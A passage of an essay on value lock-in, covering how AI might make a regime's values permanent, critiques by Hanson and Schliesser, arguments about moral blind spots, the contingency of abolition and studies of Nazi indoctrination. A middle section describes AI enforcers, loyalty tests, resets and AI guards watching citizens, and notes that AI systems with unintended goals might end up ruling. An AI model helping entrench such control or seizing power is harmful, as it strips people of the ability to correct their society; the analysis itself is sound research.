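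Wide participation would therefore reduce the danger that a few ruthless people decide everything. It would do much less for those who cannot take part, such as young children, animals and future generations. Suppose five billion adults voted on what their descendants should value, and 130 million people were born each year for the next 10,000 years. About 1.3 trillion people, or 260 for every voter, would live with the result of a vote on which they could not be consulted.

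## How long the first choice could last

Such a vote would bind people for 10,000 years only if something kept its result in force, and no government has lasted nearly that long.

### Why past rulers could not make their values last

Outsiders have brought down many regimes. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years, and the Aztec Empire lasted about a century before Spanish invaders and their local allies destroyed it. Foreigners can also change a society without conquering it. *AGI and Lock-in*, by Finnveden and colleagues, gives the example of Japan, which had almost no guns during a long period of isolation but rearmed after an American fleet arrived in 1853. The paper also cites the economist Bryan Caplan, who argues that Soviet party members lost faith in communism because they could see that people elsewhere were richer and happier.

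Rulers also die, and their successors often want something else. Caplan thinks this was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. But the researcher Anders Sandberg found that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged. Both could be right if most dictators lose power before old age matters, but the few who rule until they die, as Stalin and Mao did, are the ones whose deaths change the most.

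Soldiers and officials can turn against a ruler too, and conditions change in ways no ruler plans for. Farming brought people together in larger groups and probably made them more willing to accept hierarchy. The printing press helped Protestantism spread.

Some writers think future technology could remove all these obstacles, though the early arguments for this were thin. Karnofsky (2021), in *Weak point in “most important century”*, admitted that his own treatment of lock-in was "pretty hand-wavy" and that no detailed technical report supported it. Finnveden and colleagues published such a report the following year.

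### How small the yearly risk would have to be

If a regime has a 1 per cent chance of losing power each year, its chance of surviving for t years is 0.99^t. That chance falls to one half after about 69 years (ln 0.5 ÷ ln 0.99) and to about 1 in 23,000 after a thousand years.

To have an even chance of lasting a million years, the regime would need a yearly risk of ending of about 7 in 10 million (1 − 0.5^(1/1,000,000)), roughly 14,000 times smaller than a risk of 1% a year. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the risk that natural disasters will cause human extinction or permanent collapse this century at about 1 in 10,000, or 1 in a million per year. These disasters alone could therefore be slightly too dangerous for a regime that needed living humans, even if nobody ever rebelled. The regime would have to eliminate nearly every danger, not just make coups rarer.

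People don't know the yearly risk, which this arithmetic treats as known. If there is a 90 per cent chance that the regime faces the ordinary risk of 1 per cent a year, and a 10 per cent chance that technology has cut the risk to 1 in 10 million a year, the regime has about a 9 per cent chance of lasting a million years. Almost all of that chance comes from the second possibility. Someone who doubts that the technology would work can therefore still have reason to worry about it.

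### Copying a goal exactly

Writing lets people pass on their values after death, but it leaves out a great deal. Nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they think of gene editing. Finnveden and colleagues suggest storing a mind instead, such as a detailed computer emulation of a founder's brain or an AI system that had questioned the founders at length about difficult cases. Later officials could run it and ask for its judgement.

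The stored mind must not decay, and preventing that is the easiest part of the problem. The institution could keep several copies and go by the majority wherever they differ. If each copy of a digit has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, the majority of three copies will be wrong about 3 times in a million, and the majority of five about once in 100 million. These rates hold only if the errors are independent, and a fire could destroy every copy in a building. Keeping copies on different continents would prevent a single fire or earthquake from destroying them all.

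In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind in the 1950s and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. But Finnveden and colleagues point out that people's goals are partly about themselves, so copies of one person could easily fight over which of them should benefit. They expect purpose-built AI systems to make better guardians.

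Values also change because children grow up with different values from their parents. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science usually advances as older scientists die and younger ones replace them. MacAskill wonders whether moral progress works the same way. If it does, parents who could choose their children's moral views might stop that progress, even without a dictator.

The economist Robin Hanson objects in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022) that immortality does not make values stable. He notes that firms, cities and nations can outlive all their members, yet their values often change greatly. People change their values during a single lifetime. Software does not age, but programmers keep altering it, and old programs stop working as everything around them changes. These are good reasons to doubt that a ruler would keep the same values just by staying alive. They are weaker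 if the original ruler is stored and can be brought back unchanged to judge whether those values have been betrayed, which a firm can't do with its founder.

### Enforcement by loyal machines

A stored goal has no effect unless someone carries it out. MacAskill describes how a dominant government might make a constitution permanent. It would train an AI system to enforce the constitution, and design all military and police machines to obey that system in any dispute. As the AI systems learned more, the government would periodically reload the original version to check that they had kept to their task. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution, instead of relying on the Supreme Court. Two countries could enforce a treaty in the same way if each could inspect the other's machines.

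Finnveden and colleagues add that the institution could return its AI systems to a tested state as often as it liked, put them through simulated crises to see whether they stayed loyal, and have copies that had learned little supervise copies that had learned a lot. It could also use AI guards to watch everyone else. In 2022, it cost about $10 an hour to rent roughly as much computing power as a human brain has, and they expect the price to fall much further. They think even one AI guard per citizen would eventually take up only a small share of the economy, though so many would probably be unnecessary.

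All this depends on developers being able to give an AI system the goal they intend, which nobody knows how to do reliably. Finnveden and colleagues think lock-in requires solving only an easier version of this problem. The systems wouldn't need to be smarter than people, and they could be slow and expensive, because a dominant government could ban competing systems. They add that if developers never solved the problem but kept building more powerful systems, the likely result would be rule by AI systems with unintended goals rather than a return to ordinary human history.

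Even a system that starts with the right goal might not keep it. Hanson doubts that AI systems will store their values in a separate part that learning doesn't change. Finnveden and colleagues partly agree, since human values seem to be scattered among many habits and intuitions. They therefore trust resets and supervision more than any single system. They consider their arguments about copying goals and defending against disruption solid, but are less certain that systems would stay loyal over long periods.

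### Situations the founders did not foresee

Suppose a society's founders order their machines to protect the family forever. Thousands of years later, when people live as software and can duplicate themselves, someone asks whether two copies of one person count as sisters. A stored mind asked to settle this would first have to learn a lot about the new world, and what it learned might change its values. Its answer might also depend on who explained the situation.

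Finnveden and colleagues would start up many copies of the original, give them the facts and arguments in different orders, and let them discuss the question. If the copies still disagreed, the institution could choose an option that was clearly not disastrous and keep its machines away from that question in future. An institution very afraid of change could ban philosophy, or even halt technological development so that no new questions arose.

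Agreement among the copies would make the ruling consistent, but if the founders' values contained no answer, even faithful copies would be adding to those values. A stagnant society would avoid this difficulty. Finnveden and colleagues are most confident about lock-in lasting millions of years on Earth, partly because a stagnant society could achieve it. Founders who valued discovery would give up much more by accepting stagnation than founders who only wanted everyone to observe one religion. So the easiest values to preserve may be simple ones that don't involve discovery.

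Individuals could also stop their own minds from changing. MacAskill imagines a zealot who makes herself so certain of her religion that no evidence could move her. Others might give in to social pressure and, for example, make themselves permanently unable to reconsider an opinion that their neighbours find disgusting. If these people lived for a very long time and held power, their early decisions about themselves would affect everyone else.

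### The end of outside competition

A society with fixed values might still lose to a rival that could adapt. To last, it would need to have no rivals, or only rivals that could not defeat it.

MacAskill thinks one country or alliance could well become dominant if AI systems began to speed up AI research, because even a small lead might then grow very quickly. A world government would face no invasions, and its people would have no happier neighbours to envy. Once scientists had made every major discovery, no new weapon or way of communicating would destabilize it. Natural disasters would also matter less than they do to us, because machines with nuclear power or years of stored energy could survive when dust from a large asteroid impact or volcanic eruption blocked the sun.

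Hanson finds the takeover the least convincing part. He can easily imagine a world of competing immortals. He thinks a single permanent ruler might emerge only if an AI system improved itself so fast that it overpowered everyone else, and he has long doubted that this will happen. He also expects that any power ruling Earth would meet competing alien civilisations in about a billion years, so he thinks it is wrong to say its rule would last forever. Finnveden and colleagues agree that aliens might end a lock-in. This is little comfort, since bad values could still last for a billion years.

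Finnveden and colleagues' claim about duration assumes that most of the world's economic and military powers agree to set up the institution. In *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, a post on the blog Crooked Timber, the philosopher Eric Schliesser (2022) replies that the danger would then arise only if there were something close to world peace, which he thinks is utopian, especially under the stress of climate change.

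He is right that their claim doesn't show that lock-in is likely. They say they are arguing mainly about what is feasible. A dominant institution could also arise without an agreement, if one country defeated or outgrew the others. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how likely it is that one power will become dominant, and the reports and reviews offer more judgement than measurement on this.

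### Dividing resources early

Values could also last in a world with many rulers if none of them could conquer another. Castles and trenches once gave defenders a large advantage, but attackers eventually found ways round them. MacAskill suggests that the distances between stars might permanently favour defence. If so, whoever first held a star system could keep it indefinitely, and the first division of space would be largely permanent.

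The rule for dividing space would therefore matter a lot. If settlers could keep whatever they reached first, the most powerful groups at that moment would get nearly everything. An auction would favour whoever was richest at the time. Settlement could begin sooner than it sounds. MacAskill says that minutes or hours of the sun's total energy output would probably be enough to send small spacecraft, at close to the speed of light, to every star system in the Milky Way and to the galaxies beyond. The spacecraft would carry an AI system and tiny robots that could build an industry on arrival.

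Nobody knows whether defenders would have the advantage, since neither the weapons nor the settlements exist. Even if defenders had the advantage, owners could trade territory or change their minds about how to use it. A permanent division of space would be more likely to preserve each group's share of power than its values.

### Gaining time in steps

A ruler could extend its hold on power in stages, without a million-year plan from the start. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". In his example, a world government can at first make itself secure for only 10 years. It uses those years to become secure for another 20, then uses the 20 to secure another 40, and so on.

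Seventeen such periods would add up to more than a million years. If the government had a 95 per cent chance of surviving each one, it would have about a 42 per cent chance of surviving all seventeen (0.95¹⁷). If its chance of failing started at 5 per cent and halved with every period, its chance of surviving all seventeen would be about 90 per cent. Its survival therefore depends heavily on whether rulers keep getting better at staying in power, and an early failure would end the process.

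Finnveden and colleagues point out that AI systems think much faster than people, so wars and revolutions that used to take decades might come within a few years. Even leaders who only wanted to live out their lives in safety might therefore have to make society far more stable than it is now. Once they had done so, making that stability last much longer might take little extra effort.

### Whether history is like molten glass

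In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill compares history to molten glass, which can be blown into many shapes while it is hot but later sets. His example is ancient China, where many philosophies competed during the Hundred Schools of Thought period and the culture could have gone in several directions. By the Song dynasty, change was still possible but much harder. He thinks the whole world is now in a period like the Hundred Schools, and that advanced AI could end that period.

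Schliesser replies that MacAskill never gives a way to measure how easily a society can change. MacAskill also describes modern culture as rather uniform, which fits badly with the idea that it is unusually open. A commenter on Schliesser's post argued that values varied far more before colonialism than today. Schliesser adds that the Hundred Schools period is also known as the Warring States period, when China had no empire to impose one outlook. The variety may therefore have had political causes, and different institutions might have preserved it. He doesn't think variety requires war; free speech or a complex division of labour might also sustain it.

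He has another objection to the comparison between AI and writing. MacAskill says that writing let ideas keep their influence for thousands of years and that AI could extend this to millions. But writing also greatly increased the number of ideas. AI might do the same, so a technology that preserves values doesn't necessarily reduce their variety.

These objections seriously weaken the claim that the present is a uniquely open moment, but they do less to weaken the claim that values could become fixed at some point. Finnveden and colleagues argue for this second claim without assuming that the present is special. If a society has some constant chance each year of falling into a permanently stable state, it will almost certainly do so eventually. With a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000, it would have an even chance of doing so within about 700 years, and a 99 per cent chance within about 4,600.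 The argument is weakest in assuming that the chance stays constant, since people might learn to avoid such states. Finnveden and colleagues answer that a society which had made them permanently unlikely would already have stabilised itself to some extent. That is true, but a society that had permanently protected its openness would be very different from one that had permanently banned dissent.

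### Values, procedures and shares of power

A society can make different things permanent. The parliament in Rini's example might lock in a particular value by editing every future child to be trusting and having machines guard the edit forever. It might instead lock in a procedure by guaranteeing that each generation could vote on whether to keep the edit. Or it could lock in a distribution of power by reserving most of the votes for its own supporters and their descendants.

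Locking in a procedure seems the least dangerous kind of lock-in, because later people could still change their values. Finnveden and colleagues think it might be good for an institution to resist every source of change except a few that people endorse, such as voting or moral reflection. But such an institution would need many of the same guards and copies as a tyranny. A procedure can also stay in force after it stops serving its purpose. If each generation can design the next, one majority could create children who would always vote as it did, and elections would continue without changing anything.

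Locking in a distribution of power leaves more open than locking in values, because the heirs of the parliament's supporters might become quite different from their ancestors. But if the first supporters lived forever and never changed their minds, locking in their power would also lock in their values.

Early procedures can also preserve values for a long time. MacAskill suggests that the American founders may already have done this by writing liberal ideas into a constitution that has lasted, with amendments, for more than two centuries. If the United States led in AI and built those ideas into permanent institutions, the founders would have influenced the far future without any of the technologies described here. He cares more about how values persist than about whether any ruler or government does, and he counts a procedure for revising values as part of those values.

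In his book, MacAskill suggests international rules to stop any one country from becoming too populous, and centuries of safe reflection before humanity does anything irreversible. These proposals are meant to keep the future open, but Hanson warns that any central power strong enough to enforce such rules could itself fix values permanently. He thinks competition might also lead to one set of values in the end, but much more slowly.

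### Whether the outcome is already settled

If a choice made this century could last for millions of years, people who care about the distant future have reason to do more than prevent extinction. MacAskill estimates that events this century will remove about a third of the variance in how good the future might be, and that most of that reduction will come from things other than extinction or AI systems taking power from humanity. He adds that even extinction might not leave our part of the universe empty. If another intelligent species had a 50% chance of evolving on Earth, and aliens had a 50% chance of arriving if no such species evolved, there would be a 25% chance of the region staying empty.

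*Beyond Existential Risk* (MacAskill and Assadi, 2026) argues against Maxipok, Nick Bostrom's principle that people who want to do good impartially should maximise the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe. An existential catastrophe is extinction or a drastic and permanent loss of humanity's potential. In the paper's example, governments are deciding whether to form a strong world government because terrorists could make deadly new diseases. The world government would cut the risk of extinction from 1 per cent to zero, but it would permanently make civilisation more authoritarian and 5 per cent less valuable. If a future that avoids extinction without a world government is worth 1, the expected value is 0.99 without one and 0.95 with one, but Maxipok favours forming it because that removes the risk of extinction.

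Bostrom offered the principle as a rule of thumb, so one invented case does not refute it. It would be a good rule if nearly all futures were either splendid or almost worthless. MacAskill and Assadi doubt this, partly because different groups may divide the available resources. A slightly larger share for groups with good values would then improve the future even if it prevented no catastrophe.

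The possible gain looks very large on some assumptions. In Forethought's *Better Futures* series (2025), MacAskill supposes that humanity has an 80 per cent chance of surviving this century and that, if it survives, the future will be worth only 10 per cent of the best possible one. Removing every threat to survival would add 2 per cent of the best possible future's value (0.2 × 0.1). Making the future as good as possible if humanity survives would add 72 per cent (0.8 × 0.9), or 36 times as much.

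But a large possible gain may be out of reach. Forethought's *Is Flourishing Predetermined?* (2026) considers someone who thinks humanity has a 10 per cent chance of flourishing. She might think the result depends on what people do. Or she might be about 90 per cent sure that humanity is bound to fall short, and fairly sure that it is bound to succeed otherwise, so that nobody's efforts would make much difference. Allowing for this second possibility roughly halves the essay's estimate of how promising it is to work on improving the future. The essay therefore recommends, other things being equal, working on problems whose difficulty people understand better.

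## What earlier ages would have preserved

The harm of making a society's values permanent depends on how good those values are, and history offers some evidence about that. Nearly every earlier society approved of things that most people now find abhorrent, such as slavery, torture or wars of conquest, and many of its members sincerely believed they were right. If one of those societies had been able to steer moral development, it would probably have passed these values on to everyone after it. Its members were as sure of their values as people are today, so feeling sure is a poor reason to think our own age would choose better.

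### If the ancient Greeks had built the machine

In *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, Yudkowsky asks what the ancient Greeks should have done if they had been the first to invent superintelligence. He thinks that if they had given it their own values, they would have programmed it to value glorious death in combat. To avoid this, they would have had to allow for mistakes they did not know they were making.

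An earlier society could not just tell a machine to do what is right, because the machine needs a question it can compute. Letting the machine's goals change at random would not help, since most changes are not improvements. The society could ask it to predict what people would believe in a thousand years, but the machine would influence those beliefs. Even if the machine did nothing, people might have damaged their own minds by then while trying to make themselves happier.

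Yudkowsky answers that the Greeks should have the machine follow their coherent extrapolated volition instead of their current values. He then imagines them looking at the result before switching the machine on, being horrified to find no glorious deaths in it, and being tempted to overrule it. But if they refused to look, an error in the program might turn their world into paperclips. He suggests letting one person look and answer only yes or no. A Greek who found the future horrifying would presumably say no, though, so this safeguard might preserve the Greeks' moral mistakes as well as catch their programming errors.

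The example oversimplifies the Greeks. Aristotle defended slavery by arguing that some people are slaves by nature, and the historian Christopher Leslie Brown suggested in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, that where people defend slavery, others must have questioned it. If so, more thought might have led many Greeks to give up slavery. Yudkowsky's procedure would probably help more with practices like this, which already trouble some people, than with those nobody has thought to question.

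### Two reasons to suspect our own values

The philosopher Evan Williams (2015) argues in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe* that modern Western societies are probably doing something terrible without knowing it. He defines a moral catastrophe as serious, large-scale wrongdoing that involves many members of society. American slavery would count, but a single wrongful execution would not. He thinks slavery also implicated people who owned no slaves but bought what slaves produced.

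Williams's first argument is inductive. Most societies have had terrible moral blind spots, so ours probably has some too. The Romans prided themselves on being civilised because they had given up human sacrifice, but they still crucified people and kept slaves. His parents grew up when Americans took racial segregation for granted. If present values are correct, his generation is the first to find them obvious instead of new, and he doubts it is that special. He expects the first generation to get everything right will have parents who got nearly everything right.

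Williams says he is not a historian and relies largely on his own impressions. Modern societies may also be better at finding their mistakes than Rome was, since more of the people they harm can vote, sue or publish. That is a reason to expect fewer blind spots, but his conclusion would hold even if there were only one terrible blind spot.

One can consistently use present values to condemn the past and still consider those values unreliable, because the argument does not need them to be right. If the Romans were right about slavery, then modern societies are wrong to forbid it, so at least one of the two has made a serious mistake. This reasoning assumes moral realism, as Williams does. A subjectivist would have to say instead that many Romans would have rejected slavery if they had reflected well, and that people today would likewise reject something they now accept, which is harder to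 check.

Williams's second argument rests on probability rather than history. Suppose someone is 95 per cent sure of each of 15 independent claims, for example that their country's prisons are not a moral catastrophe and that its neglect of distant poverty is not one. The chance that all 15 are true is about 46 per cent (0.95¹⁵). With 30 claims, it falls to about 21 per cent. Williams thinks a full list would have far more than 15 items. Avoiding one mistake can also mean making the opposite one. A country trying not to fight too many foreign wars might fight too few and abandon people it should have rescued.

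Some of the possible mistakes are enormous. Americans slaughter about 100 million pigs a year. If killing a pig is even a hundredth as bad as killing a person, this is as bad as killing a million people every year.

The 46 per cent figure depends on how sure people should be of each claim and on whether their mistakes are independent. Someone who was 99 per cent sure of each of the 15 claims would have about an 86 per cent chance of being right about all of them. Moral beliefs also tend to rest on shared assumptions, so mistakes in them may not be independent. If the 15 claims were either all true or all false, the chance that they were all true would be 95 per cent, but a society that was wrong about one would be wrong about all 15. The real chance is probably between 46 and 95 per cent, which still leaves a large risk for a society about to make all its values permanent.

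Williams also describes a real attempt to protect slavery from later generations. In 1861, as Southern states were seceding, the United States Congress passed the Corwin Amendment, hoping to avoid a civil war. It would have denied the federal government the power to abolish slavery and prevented any later amendment on the subject. The states never ratified it. If they had, a determined majority might eventually have ignored it, but that would have been harder if the government had had the loyal machines that Finnveden and colleagues describe.

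Williams wants societies to look much harder for their mistakes and to stay flexible enough to correct them. For example, laws could expire unless people who had lived under them chose to renew them. He compares the urgency to that of a war, and would consider reducing privacy to help researchers, or having doctors concentrate on keeping people productive instead of prolonging the lives of the dying. He admits that these measures might turn out to be mistakes too, so a society that followed his advice too eagerly could commit new wrongs.

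### Whether slavery would have ended anyway

If societies reliably correct their moral mistakes in time, past mistakes are less alarming, because a society could avoid preserving most of its own by waiting before it steered. The abolition of slavery is the most discussed test of whether societies do correct themselves. *Antislavery in What We Owe the Future* (Wyman-McCarthy, 2023) recounts that for most of the eighteenth century, Britons who thought about the slave trade at all mostly considered it an unalterable fact. In the late 1780s a small group of activists in London began to campaign against it. Within a few years petitions flooded Parliament and people boycotted sugar. Parliament abolished the slave trade in 1807 and slavery itself in 1833, and the British navy spent decades suppressing other countries' slave trade.

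The historian Eric Williams argued in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that Britain gave up slavery because its Caribbean colonies were becoming less profitable and free-market ideas were spreading. Research from the 1970s onwards found that the slave economy was still lucrative well into the nineteenth century. Brown told 80,000 Hours that he knew of no slaveholders in the Americas who gave up slavery because it no longer paid. Parliament had to pay British slaveholders a great deal in compensation.

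Brown thinks the unlikely step was starting a movement. People had opposed particular kinds of slavery before, and enslaved people had always tried to escape, but nobody had organised a campaign to end slavery everywhere. He thinks success became far more likely once campaigners had made slavery a permanent political issue. They still needed luck, winning in 1807 and 1833 after changes of government and a reform of Parliament that had almost nothing to do with slavery.

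Brown, in *Making Sense of Moral Change*, explains why the antislavery movement began when it did. Many people already thought slavery was wrong but did nothing about it, much as people today eat meat knowing that it involves cruelty. During the American Revolution, British and American politicians began to blame each other for slavery, which made opposing it politically useful. Quakers, evangelicals and others then found that the cause also served their own aims. Brown does not think this made them insincere.

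Abolition and the Industrial Revolution happened at nearly the same time and place, and some people find it hard to believe that this was chance. Brown accepts that historians have not settled how the two were connected. He gives no weight to the popular idea that people turn against slavery as they become richer and better educated, since the richest European countries of the eighteenth century were deeply committed to it. He also doubts that machines would have ended slavery. Owners have used slaves as soldiers, servants and officials, and have exploited them sexually, and many would have gone on wanting slaves even if machines had done the field work.

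Britain's influence strengthens the case for contingency, though Brown seems to go too far in saying that no country abolished slavery independently of Britain's example or force. Readers of the blog post *Value evolution* pointed out that Pennsylvania passed its abolition law in 1780, before the London campaign began, and that revolutionary France abolished slavery in its colonies in the 1790s after the uprising in Haiti. These cases suggest more than one route to abolition. But early abolition did not always last. Napoleon restored slavery in French colonies, and France did not finally abolish it until 1848.

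Brown has made a stronger and a weaker claim about abolition. He told 80,000 Hours that the changes of the nineteenth century were very unlikely, given what the world had been like in the eighteenth. In *Making Sense of Moral Change*, he says only that they were not inevitable, and that he is not calling them unlikely or highly contingent. In both places he says that nobody can know what would have happened otherwise.

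In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill relies heavily on Brown's history. Wyman-McCarthy notes that Brown stresses the unusual circumstances after the American Revolution, while MacAskill stresses what activists chose to do. MacAskill admires Benjamin Lay, an eighteenth-century Quaker who staged shocking protests against slave owners. Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)* criticizes MacAskill for crediting moral change with ending slavery and neglecting revolution, war and the money paid to slaveowners. MacAskill is more cautious in a passage quoted in *Reclaiming Moral Capital*, where he calls abolition "at least arguably" significantly contingent.

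The complaint about violence matters for steering because fear of revolt and years of resistance by enslaved people put pressure on slave societies that pamphlets could not. A slave society able to shape its children's minds could have removed both the wish to rebel and its free citizens' guilty consciences. Both sides in the dispute about contingency should therefore agree that such a society might have kept slavery. They disagree about what would happen if nobody steered. If abolition was nearly certain, slavery would have ended without steering, but if it depended on a few campaigners and a lost war, a society might still keep slaves after centuries of waiting.

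### Whether later values only look better

The discussion so far has assumed that abolition was an improvement. Phil Goetz argues in *Value evolution* that people can have no evidence that morality has improved. He challenges readers to describe a society that believes for a hundred years that an earlier age had better values, but does not adopt them. He thinks this is impossible, because a society that judged those values to be better would already hold them. If every society must prefer its own values, our preference for ours is no evidence that morality has improved.

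One reader replied that people throughout history have believed that values were decaying, as in the Greek myth of the Ages of Man. Another answered that such people usually thought their ancestors had followed shared standards more closely, not that their ancestors had better standards. This answer preserves Goetz's point but narrows it.

Another reader imagined that a modern visitor to ancient Rome would be horrified by slavery and gladiators, while a Roman visiting the present might only be surprised that people manage without them. If so, Romans accepted slavery mainly because they thought they needed it. But others suggested that the Roman would be appalled by modern attitudes to slavery and religion, just as many people today would be appalled by a future that forgave every criminal, even if crime fell as a result.

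Goetz is right that a society's approval of its own values is weak evidence that they are good, but there is other evidence. Some values changed when people discovered that a belief behind them was false. Defenders of slavery used to say that slaves were prisoners from just wars whose captors had spared their lives. According to Brown, people had come to regard this as a convenient fiction by the middle of the eighteenth century. Slaves also risked mutilation by trying to escape, long before anyone with modern values could judge their owners. Their objections would not convince someone who thought that slaves did not matter, but they are evidence about slavery that does not depend on hindsight.

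Goetz also claims that people adopt moral advances when those in power gain from them. He says the American North opposed slavery because its growing season was too short to make slaves worth keeping all year, and that farm machines would soon have made the South give up slavery too. Readers objected that factories can use workers all year, and that machines did not pick most cotton until the mid-twentieth century. British abolition also fits his claim poorly, since slavery was still profitable. He could say that abolition brought politicians other benefits, such as popularity or a claim to national virtue. Brown would agree that abolition had to seem useful to important people. But if any benefit counts, Goetz's claim fits almost any change, and we can't use it to predict which changes will happen.

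### Progress, regress and drift

People can adopt better values for reasons unrelated to their merit. In Britain, gentlemen kept duelling despite many moral arguments against it, as Hopster, Arora and colleagues (2022) discuss in *Pistols, pills, pork and ploughs*. The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah thinks duelling declined partly because the aristocracy was losing its status and businessmen and tradesmen had begun to duel, so a duel no longer did much for a gentleman's honour. Hopster and colleagues add that the pistol helped spread the custom to the middle class. Most people would now call the end of duelling an improvement, but the process looks more like moral drift than reflection. Hopster and colleagues avoid calling such changes progress or regress.

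In *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell argue that people can extend moral concern to outsiders, but mostly do so when they feel safe from disease, violence and hostile groups. When people feel threatened, or a propagandist persuades them that they are, their concern tends to shrink again. Buchanan and Powell agree with Goetz that circumstances influence values, but unlike him, they think some of the resulting changes are real improvements, which people can lose. If they are right, the time at which a society learned to steer its moral development would matter a great deal. A country that learned during a war or an epidemic might make permanent much narrower values than it would have chosen ten years earlier.

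In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that past moral improvement will continue by itself. They suggest that liberal values may have spread in one large wave that could have gone another way. If China had industrialised first, modern values might be less individualistic, and if Germany had won the Second World War, they might be much more authoritarian. Countries may also have adopted similar values to make trade easier and war less likely. None of these causes would reliably produce further improvement.

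They also think people overlook moral decline, partly because it is often taboo to say that an older view was better. They illustrate this with total utilitarianism, the view that the best world is the one with the most total wellbeing. If American women had kept having at least four children each on average, the United States would now have more than a billion people, most of them presumably glad to be alive. A total utilitarian might therefore see the move to smaller families as a huge loss. Few people share that view, but many could accept another of their examples, factory farming, which did not exist in 1900 and now kills more than 70 billion land animals a year.

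The history of moral change therefore includes gains and losses, and people disagree about which are which. It gives a society some reason to expect its values to change, but much less reason to expect them to improve. This weakens the case for leaving values to chance, though it does not make present values any safer to preserve.

### Judging one history from its end

Historians cannot rerun the eighteenth century, and a single outcome is weak evidence of how likely it was. A 90 per cent chance is less than twice a 50 per cent chance, so the fact that abolition happened hardly helps anyone choose between those estimates. Brown also believes that small differences can have large effects. He thinks that if Thomas Clarkson, the young organiser he considers the movement's most important figure in England, had died of smallpox at six, there might still have been a British antislavery movement,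 but a different one.

Even that overstates what we can learn from the outcome, because people usually ask about the changes they admire. If the antislavery movement had never begun, people might now be asking whether some other change was bound to happen.

Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Brown for 80,000 Hours, suggested that if many similar movements had sprung up independently, they would probably have had a common cause, and abolition would look less like luck. But Brown thinks the campaign for women's rights grew directly out of the campaign against slavery, and that the American civil rights movement later made the gay rights movement more likely. If each movement helped to start the next, they are not separate tests of whether abolition was luck. The abolition of slavery in every country does not provide nearly two hundred separate tests either, because Britain pushed so many governments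 towards it.

The same problem affects Evan Williams's inductive argument. Past societies copied, conquered and descended from one another, so their shared blind spots are weaker evidence about all possible societies than a long list of examples suggests. These societies also could not permanently set their descendants' values. Some politicians tried to protect slavery from later generations with the Corwin Amendment, but they wanted to prevent a war and might have hesitated if they had thought the amendment could never be undone.

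Past errors also do not show which present values are mistaken. A British reformer in 1750 who accepted that his age was probably doing something terrible would still have had to guess what it was. He might well have chosen drunkenness or neglect of the Sabbath, and made his descendants sober and devout but still willing to own slaves.

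## States that tried to change their people's values

In the twentieth century, several governments went much further than a reformer of 1750 could have. They rewrote schoolbooks, enrolled children in youth movements and controlled broadcasting to raise citizens with particular values. They had none of the technology that worries Rini and MacAskill, but their efforts provide some evidence of how far a state can change what people value and how long the change lasts.

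If people in a country with racist schools hold racist views, they may have learned them at school, or people who already held those views may have set up the schools. Researchers can't randomly assign a nation's children to different kinds of school to find out, so economists look for natural experiments, in which a border, a birth year or the date of a reform exposes some people to a programme but not others who are similar. East German schools, for instance, admitted children by date of birth, so two children born a few days apart could have spent different lengths of time in socialist schools by the time the regime fell. A consistent difference in views between many such pairs would probably come from the schooling. The method works only if the groups were alike beforehand and nothing else happened to just one of them.

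### Germans who grew up under the Nazis

Few governments have tried harder than the Nazis to change children's values. Schools taught racial doctrine throughout the curriculum. Children also had to join the Hitler Youth, and 45 of the 105 pages in its official training handbook were about race. *Nazi indoctrination and anti-Semitic beliefs in Germany* (Voigtländer and Voth, 2015) compared Germans who grew up under this programme with those born earlier or later.

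The study used a national survey that asked seven questions about Jews in 1996 and 2006. Its sample was about 5,300 people with German parents and grandparents, living in 264 towns and cities. It counted respondents as committed antisemites if they chose one of the two most hostile of seven possible answers to each of three questions. These asked whether Jews have too much influence in the world, are partly to blame for their own persecution, and exploit their status as victims for money.

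About 3.6 per cent of people born outside the 1930s met this standard. People born in the 1930s were 5.8 percentage points more likely to meet it, after allowing for education and other differences. The gap was 3.9 points when Voigtländer and Voth compared them only with other Germans born before 1950, who were closer in age. Average attitudes differed less. On a scale from 1 to 7, the 1930s group scored 0.35 points above everyone else's average of 3.15.

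So about nine in ten people born in the 1930s were not committed antisemites when they were surveyed. Most of them may never have absorbed the lessons, or may have absorbed them and later changed their minds. Nobody asked the same questions in 1945, so the study can't show how quickly any such beliefs faded. It does show that a 12-year regime still had a measurable effect on people's beliefs more than fifty years after it fell.

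Men born in the 1920s also grew up under the Nazis, but they are not unusually likely to be committed antisemites. Voigtländer and Voth think this is because many of the most fanatical died in the war, since they often volunteered for the Waffen-SS, which had very high casualties. In places with more antisemitic activity, fewer men of that age survived to answer the survey. If this explanation is right, the survey understates how many people the Nazis convinced.

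The programme worked best where prejudice was already common. Several small parties campaigned against Jews in German elections between 1890 and 1912. The estimates imply that where those parties' vote share had been 10 percentage points higher, people born in the 1930s were about 4.4 points more likely to be committed antisemites, while people born in other decades were only about 0.4 points more likely. Parents may have been part of the reason, since Voigtländer and Voth had found signs in *(Re-) Shaping Hatred* (2012) that antisemitic attitudes pass from parent to child. In towns with especially many extremists in the 1930s generation, even people born after 1975 were more antisemitic than the old election results would predict.

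Voigtländer and Voth believe that schools and youth groups were the main cause. They argue by elimination, because the numbers of radio subscribers, cinema seats and Nazi party members in a town did not predict how much more antisemitic its 1930s generation was than its other generations. They could not test the effect of schools and youth groups directly, since every German child went through the schools and the Hitler Youth, which left no untouched group of the same age for comparison. Results for single birth years would help. If schools were the main cause, the effect should be much larger for people born in 1930, who could have spent nine years in Nazi schools, than for those born in 1939, who spent hardly any time in them.

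People born in the 1930s also grew up with bombing, hunger and the deaths of fathers, which those born ten years later mostly escaped. These hardships may have made some of them resent attention to Jewish victims, regardless of what they had learned at school. This would not easily explain why the effect was much stronger in places that had voted for antisemitic parties before 1914, though hardship might have revived old prejudices there.

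### East and West Germany

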